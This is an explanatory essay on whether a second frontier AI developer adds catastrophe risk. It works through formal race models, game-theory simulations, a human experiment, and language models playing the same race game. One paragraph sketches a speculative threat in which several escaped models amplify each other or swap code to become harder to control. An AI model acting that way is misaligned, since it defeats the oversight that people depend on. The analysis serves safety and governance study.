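# Race dynamics and the risk added by a second AI developer

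## How to count the risk a second developer adds

A frontier developer is a company or project that builds AI systems that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. The gravest worry about these companies is catastrophe, meaning a disaster caused by AI that harms all parties, including the developer's rivals. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) attributes this danger to misalignment, which means that an AI system has aims its makers never meant it to have. As models become more capable, misalignment becomes more likely and the models become harder to control.

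The number of developers matters as well as the care each one takes, because the harm would reach everybody. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Leaders of other American AI firms soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount the episode in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and point out that one obstacle to pacing is that each firm may think a rival will press ahead if it slows down itself.

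That obstacle exists only because there is a rival, and some critics think creating one was the original mistake. When OpenAI launched in 2015, DeepMind was already working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, later said the launch had a "huge negative impact", and readers of the forum LessWrong debated that claim in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*. One commenter listed among the harms that there were now "two world-leading AGI labs, not one", which makes coordination harder, but granted that more labs would plausibly have appeared anyway.

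In another LessWrong discussion, *Is there an analysis of the common consideration that splitting an AI lab into two…*, the questioner considers lab splits in general, using the founding of Anthropic by former OpenAI staff as an example. The concern is that people who used to cooperate will compete, so they will hurry and neglect safety work relative to capabilities. The questioner also gives reasons to doubt this. The two labs may compete on safety too, for instance to attract talent. A split may make everyone less productive, or end the open publication of research that had been helping others make progress. A competing lab may also have been inevitable.

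Nobody in these exchanges offers numbers, which makes it hard to tell a mild claim from a strong one. The mild claim is that a second developer adds some risk, and the strong claim is that it more than doubles the risk the first developer would have posed alone.

### Terms for the case of two developers

The leader is the developer already in the field when another, the entrant, joins. ("Leader" also means whoever is ahead in a race, which at the start is normally the same company.) A race is a contest in which finishing first brings an advantage and a developer can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a very simple mathematical model of this. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety precautions, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first, so a team can win by being more capable or by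 taking fewer precautions.

Researchers who model such races look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own choice. For example, when the front rows of a theatre have stood up, anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage, so everyone stays standing, even though they would all see just as well if everyone sat.

A developer's own risk is the chance that its systems cause the catastrophe. The leader's own risk may rise when a rival is present, because the leader spends less on safety, has less time, or stops holding back. This increase is the induced risk. A developer's counterfactual risk is the risk with it present minus the risk if it had never entered. Other developers may still be present if it stays out, and replacement is the case in which a similar developer would have entered instead.

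*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls any difference of this kind marginal risk and the whole amount absolute risk. Marginal risk depends on the baseline. A company can compare its new model with what people manage unaided, the models of 2023, its own previous model, or a competitor's model. If the competitor's model is already dangerous, the company's contribution looks small by that comparison. Counterfactual risk uses a world without the entrant as its baseline, and it covers the whole field rather than one firm's products. In the 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, Anthropic also treats the risk to the whole ecosystem as what matters for society.

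### Separate chances and shared causes

Suppose first that the entrant is exactly as careful as the leader and that the leader carries on as before. Each has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe. The leader avoids one with probability 1 − *p*. If the two chances are independent, both developers avoid one with probability (1 − *p*)², so the total risk is

1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*².

Take away the *p* that was there already and the entrant's addition is *p*(1 − *p*). This is a little less than *p*, because in some cases both developers would have failed, and the second failure adds nothing to a catastrophe that was coming anyway. For *p* = 5% the total is 9.75% and the entrant adds 4.75 points. Williams and colleagues use the round version of this sum when they write that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, two could double it. (With independence the exact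 figure is 1.99%.)

The arithmetic is the same when risk builds up over time. Gan uses a hazard, which is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11% over a year. With two independent developers, each with this hazard, the probability is about 21%.

Independence is a strong assumption for companies that train similar systems by similar methods. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) replace it with a correlation ρ that runs from 0, for independent risks, to 1, for risks with the same cause. If λ is the chance that one firm's technology is unsafe, the chance that both are unsafe is λ² + ρλ(1 − λ). The entrant adds risk only when its own system is unsafe and the leader's is safe, which has probability (1 − ρ)λ(1 − λ). This matches the formula above when ρ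 = 0 and falls to zero when ρ = 1, where the total stays at 5% because the entrant's system is unsafe only if the leader's is too. They expect ρ to be positive because developers adapt most leading language systems from a small set of underlying models, and so may inherit the same faults.

Nobody knows how high ρ is for catastrophic failures, because there has been no such failure to measure it on. The ρ = 1 case also depends on Choi and colleagues' assumption that an unsafe technology is certain to cause its disaster as soon as a firm deploys it. If a shared flaw only sometimes leads to disaster, a second developer with the same flaw adds risk because its deployment creates another chance for the disaster to happen.

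Other researchers also conclude that a second developer adds zero risk, but from different assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winning team's AI can cause the disaster. If both teams are equally careful, the risk is the same whichever one wins. With even odds, the leader's risk drops from 5% to 2.5%, the entrant carries the other 2.5%, and the total stays at 5%. Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard depend on the higher of the two firms' capabilities, so an entrant that stays behind the leader adds nothing directly. Such assumptions suit a world in which the first or strongest system determines the outcome, but they fit badly if several systems of similar strength are in use at once, or if a lab in second place has a system strong enough to get out of control.

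Gan counts the risk in two ways. In the main version, each of *N* labs carries 1/*N* of a fixed industry hazard. This isolates the effect of competition on behaviour, but Gan warns that it does not estimate how an actual extra lab would change the risk. The alternative version fixes the hazard per lab, so each new lab adds its own.

The table compares these counting rules for two developers, each with a 5% chance of failure. In the row for the winner's system, 5% is each developer's chance of failure if it wins. The last column is for the case where behaviour changes, and shows how high both developers' chances of failure would have to rise for the strong claim to be true.

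| How the two failures relate | Total risk | Added by entry | Level both must pass for entry to add more than 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never together, each at its full 5% | 10% | 5 points | 5% |
| Independent | 9.75% | 4.75 points | 5.13% |
| Half correlated (ρ = 0.5) | 7.38% | 2.38 points | 6.82% |
| Same cause (ρ = 1) | 5% | 0 | 10% |
| Only the winner's system can fail | 5% | 0 | 10% |

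The second developer adds at most 5 percentage points of risk, because the chance that at least one of two events happens is never greater than the sum of their chances. An entrant as careful as the leader therefore cannot add more than the leader's own risk unless it changes the leader's behaviour. The strong claim holds only if the entrant is more reckless than the leader or there is induced risk.

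How much extra risk the strong claim requires, whether from a more dangerous entrant or from competition, depends heavily on how the companies' failures are related. If the failures are independent, a small increase is enough. If the leader stays at 5%, an entrant at 5.3% adds more than 5 points, and if the two are equally careful, competition need only raise each company's risk from 5% to a little over 5.1%. If both would fail from the same cause, competition has to double the risk at each company. If only the winner's system can fail and each company is equally likely to win, an entrant facing an unchanged leader has to be three times as dangerous, at 15%. Two people may therefore agree about how companies behave under pressure and still disagree about the strong claim, because one assumes separate accidents and the other a single shared one.

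The argument has a gap because it assumes that the two developers' systems do not make each other more dangerous. Williams and colleagues raise the possibility that several escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behaviour, or exchange code and become harder to control than any one of them alone. An equally careful entrant could then add more than *p* even if no one changed their conduct. The definition of induced risk covers part of this effect, since the entrant's systems would make the leader's more likely to cause a catastrophe. The mechanism is speculative, though, and no one has quantified it.

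### A worked example

In this invented example, the leading developer has a 4% risk of causing a catastrophe when it works alone. When a second developer enters, the leader responds to the competition by testing less and releasing sooner, which raises its risk to 7%. The second developer's own risk is 6%.

This calculation treats the two accidents as mutually exclusive, because each figure is the chance that a given developer causes the catastrophe and only one can be the cause. The figures can therefore be added. The total risk is 13% with the entrant and 4% without it, so entry adds 9 percentage points, of which 6 are the entrant's own risk and 3 are induced risk. The strong claim holds because 9 is more than 4.

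In this example, the strong claim should be judged against the 4% risk of a leader left alone. The entrant's staff could truthfully say that their laboratory is safer than their rival's, at 6% against 7%, but their own arrival raised the rival's risk to that level.

Now bring in replacement. Suppose there was a probability of two thirds that an identical entrant would have come had this one stayed out. In those cases the total would have been 13% in any event, and this company's decision to enter changed nothing. In the remaining third it added the full 9 points. The expected addition is

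⅓ × 9 + ⅔ × 0 = 3 points,

which is below the leader's 4. With the other figures unchanged, the strong claim survives only if the probability of replacement is under five ninths, about 56%.

The result depends on the replacement being identical. Suppose the replacement would have been more careless and carried a 10% risk, with the same effect on the leader. The total risk would then have been 17%, so the actual entrant lowers it by 4 points by taking the replacement's place. Averaged over the same odds, the expected addition falls to about a third of a point. The LessWrong questioner considered this when comparing a split with the lab that would otherwise have been founded, and noted that the split would still have the drawback of creating a rival earlier. If the replacement would have come two years later, the leader would have had two more years without a rival.

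Counterfactual risk measures only how much more likely a catastrophe is because this developer exists, not who is to blame. Some readers will still find it too convenient that a company can shrink its share of the danger by pointing to others who would have done the same. Williams and colleagues offer a legal analogy. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine can argue that its own failure to protect the worker made no difference, because the others failed too. Some courts hold all five liable anyway. For the three induced points, the candidates for blame are the entrant and the leader that cut its testing.

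Counterfactual risks also don't have to sum to the total. If the entrant working alone would also have carried a 4% risk, then by the same reasoning the leader's presence adds 9 points, and the two additions sum to 18 points when the total risk is only 13%. The sum is too high because it counts twice the three points by which the entrant raises the leader's risk and the two points by which the leader raises the entrant's. The additions therefore can't be treated as shares of the total risk, to be divided among companies in proportion to guilt.

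The example generalises into a single condition. Write *L* for the leader's risk alone, *E* for the entrant's own risk, *I* for the induced risk and *r* for the probability of an identical replacement. With mutually exclusive accidents, the strong claim is true when

(1 − *r*)(*E* + *I*) > *L*.

*E* depends on how careful the entrant is and whether its system can do any harm from second place. *I* is the hardest to estimate, and theorists have modeled it in several ways. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026), for example, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the pool from safety toward speed. Competition can raise *I* by reducing safety budgets, shortening the time left for safety work, and breaking down restraint that a lone developer could have maintained. A competitor that makes the leader more careful would make *I* negative.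 The value of *r* is a historical question that depends on who else had the money, people and intention to enter. At *r* = ⅔, the entrant's own risk and the induced risk together have to exceed three times the leader's original risk. In the example, they would have to exceed 12 points, but they total 9.

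## Competition and the pressure to spend less on safety

The simplest way a rival can raise the induced risk *I* is by making the leader afraid of losing, so that it takes fewer precautions than it would have taken alone. Armstrong and colleagues built a model of this effect that researchers studying AI races often return to. The model is short enough to work through in full, and doing so shows where its alarming numbers come from.

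### A race in which caution costs points

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which covers talent, money and anything else that helps it work fast. Capabilities are random, with every value from 0 to a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

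Dropping every precaution adds exactly 1 point to a team's score, and μ, the gap in talent between the weakest possible team and the strongest, determines how much that point matters. If μ is 4, the point equals a quarter of the gap. If μ is 0.5, a team with no talent can beat the most talented team that takes every precaution, just by ignoring safety.

The last parameter is enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of *e* = 0.4, where losing to a rival is 40% as bad as a disaster. The paper also notes that a disaster leaves every firm with a payoff of zero, so the model describes accidents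 that hurt the winner's rivals as much as the winner.

Now suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it. The teams are then all in the same position, and in the symmetric equilibrium they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

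To find that *s*, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *se*, because the team gets *s* on average when it wins and *s*(1 − *e*) when a rival does. The gain is therefore ε*se*/μ. But the team's AI is now also more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, and this costs it ε/*n*. The team has no reason to move in either direction when the gain equals the cost:

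*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ is at least *en*, no team gains by cutting safety, so every team chooses *s* = 1. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*).

In this calculation, extra rivals leave the reward for a small cut in safety unchanged but lower the harm a team can expect from it, because a team that rarely wins will rarely have to live with the dangerous system it would have built.

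When μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two completely safe teams each win half the time and have an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins about 60% of the time and its expected payoff rises to 0.54. Its rival has the same reason to cut, and once both are at 0.9, each has an expected payoff of only 0.45. The cuts continue until both teams are at 0.5. A team that then cut to 0.4 would again win about 60% of the time, but its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.24, so neither team cuts further. At that point, each team's expected payoff is half what it was at the start, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

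With the same settings, the risk is zero for one team, 50% for two, 67% for three, 75% for four and 80% for five. The second team therefore adds 50 percentage points, the third 17, the fourth 8 and the fifth 5.

The first of these jumps is so large because a lone team wins however careful it is. In this model, the only drawback of caution is that it can make a team lose the race, so a team with no rivals can be perfectly safe without giving anything up. The model thus assumes that all the risk comes from competition. With two teams, the first team's own risk rises from 0 to 25%, because it wins half the time and half its wins end in disaster. The other 25% comes from the entrant. The strong claim is then automatically true, because any added risk is greater than the lone leader's zero.

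### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for the case where each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others'. Each team's equilibrium safety level is then *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams therefore take more care than less capable ones, but the most capable team still wins. With *K* = *en* − *e* + 1, the probability of disaster is 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*K*) if μ is below *K*, and *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

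If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To overtake, the runner-up has to set its safety more than Δ below the leader's level, *s*, so the most it can expect from winning is just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The leader keeps its place by choosing the *s* that makes these two equal, which is Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap is larger than *e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when μ is below *e*. When μ is larger, the risk is higher than this formula gives by (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ).

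The table gives the probability of disaster for several settings.

| What teams know | μ | *e* | One team | Two | Three | Five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0% | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Own capability, or everyone's | 1 | 1 | 0% | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Nothing | 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability | 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 4.7% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
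| Everyone's capability | 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 26.5% |

(The zeros for one team come from the argument about a lone team rather than from the formulas, which assume that there is a rival to overtake. With μ = 0.5 and *e* = 1, for example, the no-information formula would wrongly give a lone team a 50% risk.)

The second team does not always add the most risk. In the no-information case, it adds risk only if μ is less than twice *e*. With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, for example, two teams are perfectly safe, and risk first appears with the third. With μ = 4, even five teams are safe, because skill matters so much more than recklessness.

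The row for teams that know only their own capability is an exception to the rule that more competitors mean more danger. The risk of disaster is 4.7% with two teams, 4.0% with five, and lower still with three. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks in this case, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. However, teams also gamble over a wider range of capability when there are more of them: below 3 with five teams, against below 1.5 with two. As a result, the winner takes some risk more often with five teams (24% of the time, against 14%). But a winner of five that falls in the gambling range is usually near the top of it, so its average risk there is 17%, against 33% for a winner of two.

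This exception is relevant to the third and later entrants, but it does not justify a second developer, because going from one team to two still raises the risk from zero to 4.7%. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They think that splitting a team would help only in very specific situations, and that the halves would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities. Former colleagues who start a rival lab are unlikely to meet that condition.

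Enmity is easier to change than the number of teams or the nature of the technology. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, a promise by AI firms to donate a large share of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner has to give away much of the prize, losing matters less, and the firms behave as if enmity were lower. If firms with *e* = 1 pledge half the prize, and regard money going to good causes as 40% as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls to 0.625. For two uninformed teams with μ = 1, this lowers the risk from 50% to 20% without removing a competitor. Judging the danger therefore requires some idea of how much each company has to lose by coming second, as well as how many companies there are.

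### When the lone team is not perfectly safe

Nobody thinks that a single developer of very powerful AI would be free of risk. The model can accommodate this. Suppose that even a team that takes every precaution has a probability *L* of causing a disaster, so that the winner succeeds with probability (1 − *L*)*s*. All the payoffs shrink by the same factor, 1 − *L*, and this leaves the choice of *s* unchanged. The total risk becomes 1 − (1 − *L*)*s*, and competition adds

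(1 − *L*)(1 − *s*).

With *L* = 5% and the settings that gave two teams a 50% risk, the total risk is 52.5%, and competition from the second team still accounts for 47.5 points of it. The strong claim no longer holds automatically, because it requires the risk added by competition, (1 − *L*)(1 − *s*), to be greater than the lone team's risk, *L*. At *s* = 0.5, it holds if the lone team's risk is under a third. If competition is milder and both teams stay at *s* = 0.95, it holds only if the lone team's risk is under about 4.8%.

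For two uninformed teams and a 5% baseline, the strong claim depends on whether μ is less than about 1.9 times *e*. No one has measured either quantity for the AI industry, and it isn't obvious how anyone could. The model therefore shows how competition could more than double the risk, but gives no reason to think that the real value of μ is above or below that threshold.

A lone developer might also neglect some safety work, because it costs money and delays products that investors and customers want, even when no rival is about to sell them. Armstrong and colleagues leave this out. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* assumes that safety slows the arrival of AGI, so caution has a downside even for a company without rivals. Competition then adds to an existing temptation, and a leader that was careless to begin with has less safety left to give up. The abstract also describes a critical market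 size, above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Presumably they do so because staying out would not protect them from a rival's system.

### A race in rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which a developer can have reason to be reckless even without a competitor. Two companies race to a prize *W* steps away. In each round, a company can play safe, which costs a little and moves it forward one step, or unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it forward *v* steps, where *v* is greater than 1. Each round also brings in revenue, which the companies split in proportion to their speed. The first to finish takes the prize, and they share it if they finish together.

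A company that plays unsafe may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is *p* if the company was unsafe in every round, and half of *p* if it was unsafe in half of them. In each round, others may also find out about the unsafe work, and the company then earns no revenue for that round.

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to simulate 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than calculating their best move. Some developers always play safe, some always play unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their opponent's previous move.

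When the prize is close and much larger than the revenue along the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds for *p*, the probability that an unsafe company loses its share of the prize to a setback. Two unsafe companies share the same prize as two safe ones and get it *v* times sooner, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *p*. Both are better off safe if *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*, but safe play spreads through the population only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). The 3 comes from adding up what each strategy wins against both kinds of opponent, before accounting for speed and setbacks. An unsafe company wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, for a total of 1.5 prizes, while a safe company wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of 0.5.

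For *v* = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where both companies would do better if both were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe.

Han and colleagues extend this to *N* companies in their supplement. The lower threshold stays the same, and the upper one becomes 1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *v*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. For *v* = 1.5, this gives 88% with three companies and 94% with five. They explain that a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe company, which then wins. They start from two companies, but the formula also works for one. It then gives 33%, the same as the lower threshold, so a lone company has no dilemma. The dilemma zone is 0 percentage points wide with one company, 44 with two, 55 with three and 61 with five. The Armstrong model shows the same pattern from different assumptions,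 though both models assume that the careful team loses.

When the probability of a setback is below 33%, a lone company in this game rushes, because getting the prize sooner is worth the risk. At 20%, therefore, a rival's arrival changes nobody's behavior and adds only the rival's own accidents. At 60%, a lone company plays safe, but two companies race. At 85%, companies play safe with or without a rival. Competition therefore induces risk in the middle of the range, where unsafe development is dangerous enough to deter a company with no rivals but not one that might lose the race.

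These thresholds don't carry over directly to catastrophes. Han and colleagues count only the developers' earnings when judging whether an outcome is collectively better, so a 30% chance of a setback can pass as acceptable. A public that shared the harm but not the prize would disagree. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which an unsafe company's setback destroys some or all of a safe rival's earnings. The thresholds for a nearby prize stayed the same, because a safe company that is about to lose the race has few earnings at stake.

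If the prize is far off, revenue along the way matters more than finishing first, and safe strategies prevail over much more of the range. In some settings, developers would even earn more by taking greater risks. A second company that believes AGI is decades away should therefore add less pressure than one that expects it next year.

Who competes with whom can matter as well as how many compete. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the same game on networks in which each developer competes only with its neighbours. On a regular grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the results barely changed. When a few developers had many connections and most had few, unsafe play fell in almost every setting. The simulated populations had 100 to 1,024 members, so it is hard to know what these findings imply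 for an industry with only a few frontier developers.

### People in the race game

All of this assumes that competitors respond to incentives roughly as the theory requires. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this assumption with participants recruited online. Of the 471 recruited, 340 finished, and the analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

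Each participant played a company in a technological race against another participant. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe at the same time. A safe choice moved a player one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. If both chose safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end received 100 units, worth £2.

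The winner could then lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk. Two players who always played safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always played unsafe could expect 61 each at the 10% maximum, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

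From the second round on, people still played unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two predictions, and both failed. They expected more caution at 90% than at 60%, but found practically no difference (a standardised effect size, Cohen's *d*, of −0.03). They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles in a separate task, to affect how often those people played unsafe, but found no significant effect.

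The 10% group did differ from the others, with small to moderate effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.32. The researchers added this group after seeing how people behaved in the first two. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the three groups were no longer statistically significant.

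Players seem to have paid more attention to each other than to the risk. A player's odds of playing unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so, enough to raise an even chance to about 70%. But a more detailed regression puts the ratio at 1.8 among players who had just played safe themselves. The ratio falls to 1.3, and narrowly misses statistical significance, when each pair has its own baseline rate of unsafe play. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs that were reckless throughout.

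The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe play is weaker. When both players had just been safe, the odds of unsafe play were about a quarter lower for each step of lead, but this result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048). It is no longer significant if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. For players who had just been unsafe, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they found both patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and that neither shows cause and effect.

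If both patterns are real, they affect different terms of the sum. A reckless entrant would make the leader more reckless, which raises the induced risk. An entrant that starts behind would take more chances than the leader, which raises the entrant's own risk.

The experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition, because every participant had a rival and no comparison group played alone. A lone company would collect the prize for certain. If the payoff rule for larger groups is applied to a single company, unsafe play would earn it just one extra unit per round. At the 60% and 90% levels, a lone player who cared only about money would never choose it. Real people might still have played unsafely at times out of boredom or curiosity, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole 56% to rivalry.

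### Language models in the race game

The same game has since had players of another kind. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave it to language models. For two-player races they compared seven models, with 60 individual records each, to the 340 people who had completed the earlier experiment. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% to 83%:

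| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1 to 5 |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The averages don't show how differently the models and people played. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 12% to 15% of the time whatever the risk. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but more than half of its records fitted none of the common patterns of play. People varied the most, with choices across the whole range from cautious to reckless.

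Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, which were not part of the experiment with people. They tested two models in 180 races with 6,120 decisions. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate of unsafe play rose steadily with the number of players.

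GPT-5.4-nano's figure was 54% in two-player races and 84% in three-player races, while GPT-5-nano showed no such jump. Pham and colleagues warn against reading either result as an effect of group size, because the races with more players had no matching two-player condition. Adding a player also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so any of these changes could have caused a difference.

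Some versions of the instructions included a sentence describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks, and this had a much clearer effect. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's appetite for risk, as measured in the gambling task, was almost unrelated to how they played.

It is also uncertain how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that is not among the seven in the comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. The stronger models may well do better, but the study didn't test them this way. The results from AI models are weaker evidence about competition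 between companies than the results from people. They are more relevant to a future in which AI systems themselves make decisions about development. The choice of model and the wording of its instructions could then matter as much as the number of competitors.

### From players to companies

The experiment with people supports one step of the argument, that many people will choose an option labelled unsafe, at some risk to their own earnings, when the rules reward whoever is ahead. An unusual taste for risk doesn't explain who chooses it. This counts against the hope that a race will stay safe as long as sensible people run the companies.

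The experiment is weaker evidence about the size of the effect among real AI developers. Participants played for about 20 minutes for a bonus of at most £5, and the screen showed them exactly how much risk they had built up. A frontier developer doesn't know the probability that its next system will cause a catastrophe. This could make competition more dangerous than it is in the game, because the company that most underestimates the risk will see the least reason to slow down. Other differences may make developers more cautious than the players. Fernández Domingos and Han mention regulation and concern for reputation, which their players didn't have to consider.

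Who could be harmed also differs. In the experiment, only the winner could suffer a setback, so a player who fell behind was out of danger. The researchers calculate that at the 90% level, deliberately staying half a step behind an unsafe opponent was safer than winning. A catastrophe, by contrast, would hurt a careful company in second place as much as the reckless one in front. It isn't clear whether this would make companies more or less careful. A company may decide that it has more reason to hold back, since its own recklessness could destroy everything it hopes to gain, or that its restraint is pointless if a rival will take the risk anyway.

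Most importantly, all of these studies assume that safety precautions slow development. Their rules include no precautions that also improve the product. The studies can show what people do when this trade-off exists, but no version of the game can show whether AI companies face it or how steep it is, because that depends on engineering and markets. When Armstrong and colleagues published their model in a journal in 2016, they made its practical lessons conditional on the results holding in more realistic models.

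Some later models relax other assumptions. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that the Armstrong model is static, so its teams can't watch each other's progress or coordinate along the way, whereas Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can slow down together. The Armstrong model also assumes that a team always has time to carry out the precautions it chooses, however fast its rivals are. In Gan's model, rivalry instead affects safety through the speed of development, so a company that never cuts its safety budget can still run out of time to spend it.

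## Competition and the time left for safety work

Economists have long studied the pressure to hurry. When several firms want the same patent, only the first to finish gets it, so finishing sooner both brings a firm's profits forward and improves its odds of getting them. A firm with no rivals gains from speed only because money now is worth more than money later. *Racing to Ruin* traces the formal study of such races to papers from 1979 and 1980 that relate the number of firms in a market to how hard and how fast they do research. In later models, firms can watch each other's progress, so one may overtake a rival or fall behind and become discouraged. In an ordinary patent race, haste mostly wastes effort. If the technology is dangerous, haste also leaves researchers less time to learn how to make it safe.

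Gan models those lost months. Every lab in the model spends a fixed 5% of its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) on safety research, so competition can only shorten the time safety researchers have.

### Why delay can make AI safer

The model covers a takeoff period, in which AI systems speed up AI research. The period starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's compute doubles every six months, and the lab divides it among capability research, safety research and customers. At what Gan calls full speed, a lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research and finishes the takeoff in 18 months.

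The lab would have to cut its research compute drastically to slow down by a lot. If it cuts the share of its compute spent on research from 50% to 25%, it still finishes in about 22 months. This is partly because four times the research compute only doubles the pace, and partly because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which grows month by month. At any moment the hazard is

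(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−*S*).

In Gan's terms, state hazard comes from using the models a lab already has, so it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training stronger models that may behave in new ways, so it builds up with every gain in capability. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to *S*, which multiplies all later hazards by about 0.36. A lab that reaches a given capability a year later therefore faces roughly a third of the hazard at that level.

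Gan places three quarters of the total hazard in the second half of the capability scale. At full speed, a lab takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only 3 more to reach the top.

*V*, the value of a month, is the fall in a lab's cumulative hazard (the sum of the hazards over the whole period) when it takes one month longer. A cumulative hazard of *H* means a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−*H*), so 1.39 corresponds to 75%. For a lab at full speed, an extra month of safety knowledge lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.108 and an extra month of exposure adds about 0.026, so *V* is about 0.083, or 8.3% a month. At slower speeds *V* is lower, because the lab has already removed most of the danger it can remove by waiting.

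### What a rival changes

Delay also costs a lab money. Gan sets the discount rate at 0.25% a month, or 3% a year. If all labs had to follow one rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would keep slowing down until another month of delay was worth only 0.25%.

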